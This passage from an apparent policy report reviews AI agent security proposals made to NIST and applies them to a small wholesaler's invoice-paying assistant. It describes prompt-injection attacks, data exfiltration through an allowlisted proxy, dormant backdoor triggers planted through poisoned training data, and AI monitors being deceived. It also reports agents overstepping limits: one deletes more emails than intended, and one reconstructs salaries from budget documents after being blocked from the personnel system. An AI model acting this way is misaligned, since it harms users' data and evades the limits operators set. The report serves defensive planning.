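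In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a filing by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) also start from the existing frameworks. They differ from the companies mainly in how much they would make compulsory. They want NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for what an agent is authorized to do, how it calls tools, how operators control changes to it, and how they contain it. Federal agencies would then have to require their suppliers to comply.

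Their reason is that current frameworks assume software that only executes predefined instructions. Under SP 800-53, operators are expected to trace each action to a specific actor, which is difficult when agents create other agents. NIST's guide to secure development of generative AI covers the model but not the deployed agent. Siskind and colleagues also argue that most agent failures are failures of authority, in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They give no count to support "most", but the malicious OpenClaw add-ons, which ran with access to the user's tools and data, fit the description.

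The trade association TechNet, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, warns that early mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best. It prefers the approach of aviation regulators, who set required outcomes and let manufacturers choose the design. Anthropic (2026) also argues in its filing that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs too soon. The history of approval requests supports them, because a rule requiring a person to approve every command would have made firms use a control that later caught far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did.

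A standard based on outcomes needs a way to measure them, and Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security has improved. Until there is one, each vendor can choose the benchmark that suits it. In the meantime, a few minimum requirements would help if they specify results that ordinary software can enforce. For example, "The assistant's credential cannot release a payment" leaves the vendor free to choose any model or design.

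Siskind and colleagues ask for interim guidance because federal agencies were already deploying agents in early 2026, while NIST was still developing its overlays for agents.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises only voluntary guidelines, meant to inform industry-led standards. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect the guidelines to become hard to ignore anyway, because courts may use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may adopt them. They also relay a warning from ACT, an association of app developers, that guidance written for giant cloud companies could shut out small ones. The wholesaler could face this problem if its insurer one day asks whether the assistant meets NIST's guidance, because none of its fifteen staff will work through SP 800-53.

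### Who has to do what

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from June, divides the work among everyone involved. Applied to the mailbox assistant, the main roles are:

| Role | At the wholesaler | What the Forum expects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Anticipate likely uses; keep improving resistance to prompt injection and false memories |
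| Deployer | The vendor of the assistant | Sandbox it, restrict its access, monitor it and, where appropriate, keep logs |
| Third party | The bank | Where possible, detect how far the agent's authority goes |
| User | The owner and the bookkeeper | Choose its tasks; grant and revoke permissions |

The Forum's members develop models, and its brief assigns most of the ready-made controls to deployers. This is reasonable, because a model developer can't know which folders the wholesaler will share or what its bank allows. The Forum also proposes matching guidance to the layers each party controls, so the wholesaler wouldn't be responsible for a sandbox it can't inspect.

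How much responsibility users should bear is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the possible damage grows with the permissions users grant, and wants to equip users to manage those permissions. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, puts more of the blame on the product in its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026). It calls broad credentials that never expire a basic design failure, and argues that agents should start with permission for a few defined actions and lose it unless someone renews it.

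Mallah has the better case for small firms, since a bookkeeper is unlikely to know which of a product's permissions are dangerous. But the Forum is right that short-lived permissions get in the way of recurring work. A bookkeeper who had to renew access to the mailbox every morning would soon approve the request without reading it. The vendor could renew routine access automatically and ask the bookkeeper only when the assistant needs something new.

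Siskind et al. and Mallah also want vendors to provide a bill of materials for AI systems, modelled on the component lists some software buyers already receive. Mallah's version covers the model, the surrounding software and the tools, with their versions, origins and known flaws. The wholesaler couldn't assess most of the entries, but it would know from a changed version number that its old test results no longer apply.

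Mallah doesn't think developers can be left to assess themselves, and wants people without a commercial interest in the product to identify its risks. The earlier experiments support his view, since outsiders broke defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The main obstacle to outside testing is its cost. Siskind and colleagues propose a national testing service, with the Department of Energy's laboratories as partners, for agencies that can't do their own tests. A small business would still depend on its vendor to hire outside testers.

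### A control that doesn't depend on the model

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all argue for at least one fixed control outside the model. The Forum's own wording is more cautious. In its March filing, the Forum calls for both fixed controls and defences that use reasoning. In its June brief, it advises against relying on detection alone and describes fixed limits as valuable without requiring them.

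Mallah goes further and wants fixed controls to be the main defence, with AI checkers only as a supplement. Fixed controls don't reason, so an agent can't persuade them. An agent that can deceive a person might also deceive the model that supervises it, and he cites MIT research in which supervision broke down as the supervised model became more capable than its monitor.

That last point is correct but easy to overstate. The proxy in Anthropic's Cowork applied its rule correctly and still let an attack send out the user's files, because the destination was on its allowlist.

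The software association BSA argues that agents behave too variably for rule-based controls and switch between tools too often for static policies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is a problem for rules that depend on predicting every step of the work, but not for a payment cap, which requires no prediction. Frontier Model Forum makes a stronger case for adding probabilistic defences, arguing that fixed controls alone may make an agent too restricted to be useful. For example, the wholesaler can't write a fixed rule for recognising a complaint.

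A vendor could also easily meet a requirement for one fixed control without making its assistant safer. For example, it could block gambling sites and declare that its payment assistant complies. It makes more sense to require a fixed control for each outcome the firm can't accept.

Siskind and colleagues recommend a method from Idaho National Laboratory that works this way. Engineers first list the worst outcomes, then trace how each could happen, and then change the system so that it can't. At the wholesaler, the list might contain three outcomes:

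- **A stranger receives the customer list.** The assistant can read email but can't send it, it has no web access, and the bank accepts only eight digits in the reference line.
- **False payments bankrupt the firm.** The bank stops drafts at $20,000 a month.
- **Customers' messages disappear.** The mail server refuses every deletion by the assistant's account.

The method only covers outcomes that someone has thought of, so Siskind and colleagues would combine it with monitoring and human oversight.

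### From a taxonomy to a test plan

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), NIST's draft taxonomy from November, offers testers a common vocabulary for deciding which attacks to try. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations.

A test plan for the mailbox assistant could use those categories as columns:

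| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | In use | Payment to a false account | Can email the firm | The firm's address |
| Inflated invoice | In use | Overpayment | Has a genuine supplier account; can try every month | The bookkeeper's habits |
| Flood of messages | In use | Unpaid suppliers | Controls many email accounts | The firm's address |
| Poisoned training data | Training | Misbehaviour when a chosen phrase appears | Can publish text that the developer collects | How developers gather data |

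Filling in the table exposes gaps in the test plan. If every attacker in the plan knows only the firm's address, the tester has left out the dishonest supplier. The table also shows which attacks the firm can't test itself. Frontier Model Forum warns that poisoned data can create behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, so 1,200 clean test results don't rule out such behaviour if none of the invoices contained the trigger. The wholesaler has to ask the model's developer how it checks for this. The taxonomy doesn't cover how common each attack is or how many attempts the tester should make.

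A test plan that covers only attacks also misses failures nobody intended. Anthropic describes an agent told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user may have meant only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes both groups. In another example, an agent that can't open the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read.

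Anthropic argues that NIST's usual definition of a security incident doesn't fit such cases, because it requires someone to act "without lawful authority" and these agents had permission for every step. The October 2026 practices have since added the term "control incident", but it covers uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits, so it hardly fits a misread request to delete emails either. Even without a settled definition, testers can cover the problem by including ambiguous requests from honest users. A good example for the wholesaler is "Pay Miller's invoices and everything due this week".

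Mallah would also test agents under degraded conditions, such as partial system failures and time pressure, and with contradictory instructions from different people. For the mailbox assistant, the tester could switch off the supplier database and check that the assistant leaves the invoice for the bookkeeper instead of copying the account number from it.

### What EU law will require

Some of these precautions will become legal duties in the European Union. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

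For robustness, the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Providers can achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. For cybersecurity, it requires protection against outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is an obvious case of an input designed to make a model misbehave, though the article doesn't name it.

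The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. They apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. An assistant that screens job applicants would normally be covered, while one that drafts payments to suppliers probably wouldn't. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so covered providers will have to work out what "appropriate" means for their products, with help from whatever technical standards exist by then.

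### Staged release

Developers can't test everything before launch, so some release an agent to a few people first and widen access as they learn more. They may also limit what the agent can do at first. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials, so it has less private data to leak.

Anthropic released Claude in Chrome, an assistant that operates a web browser, in stages. It began with about 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan because it considers the open web unusually hostile to agents and wanted its most experienced users to try the product first. It used what it learned from them to build more safeguards, then opened the product to all paying users. In March 2026, Anthropic still called the product a research preview.

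Anthropic attributes the wider release to lessons and new safeguards, not to meeting a target attack success rate. The test in which no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios came later, with Claude Opus 5, so it can't have justified the expansion. A stated target would have let outsiders judge whether the product was ready.

A pilot of this size is much better at finding honest mistakes than attacks. Suppose 1,000 users each start 20 browsing sessions a month, or 20,000 in total. If the assistant makes a harmful mistake in one session out of 1,000, the developer can expect 20 cases in the first month. But if one session in 10,000 meets a hostile page, and 1% of those attacks succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is

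20,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.02.

About 98% of such months would pass without a successful attack. With a million users, the same rates would produce 20 a month.

The rates may also change. Anthropic believes that most criminals still earn more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, and expects this to change as agents get access to more valuable data. A pilot that attracts few attacks is therefore little evidence of what a popular product will face, and the developer needs testers who attack the product at every stage.

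Claude Code's auto mode is better documented. Before making it the default for most users, Anthropic published how often the mode's classifier missed harmful actions, along with its more favorable false-alarm rate. Readers can therefore judge for themselves whether the results were good enough.

The wholesaler can release its own assistant in stages, with the condition for each step written down beforehand:

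| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run | Write proposed payments to a file, without access to the bank | 300 genuine invoices with no wrong account, and an explanation for every other error |
| Limited use | Draft payments to five suppliers, up to $200 each and $1,000 a month | Two months without an unexplained draft; the bookkeeper catches at least 17 of 20 planted false drafts |
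| Normal use | Draft payments to all suppliers on file, up to $2,000 each and $20,000 a month | |

During the trial run, the bookkeeper enters every payment as before, so the firm can compare the assistant's entries with the bookkeeper's without risking money. It can use last year's invoices to reach 300 sooner. If none has a wrong account, the true rate of this error on similar invoices is probably below 1%. That estimate doesn't apply to hostile invoices, which the vendor has to test separately. In limited use, the firm can lose at most $1,000 a month in payments.

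The firm also needs a rule for returning the assistant to the trial run. The assistant should go back after a model update, and replaying the same 300 invoices may take only an hour. It should also go back if it produces a draft no one can explain, even if the bookkeeper caught it.
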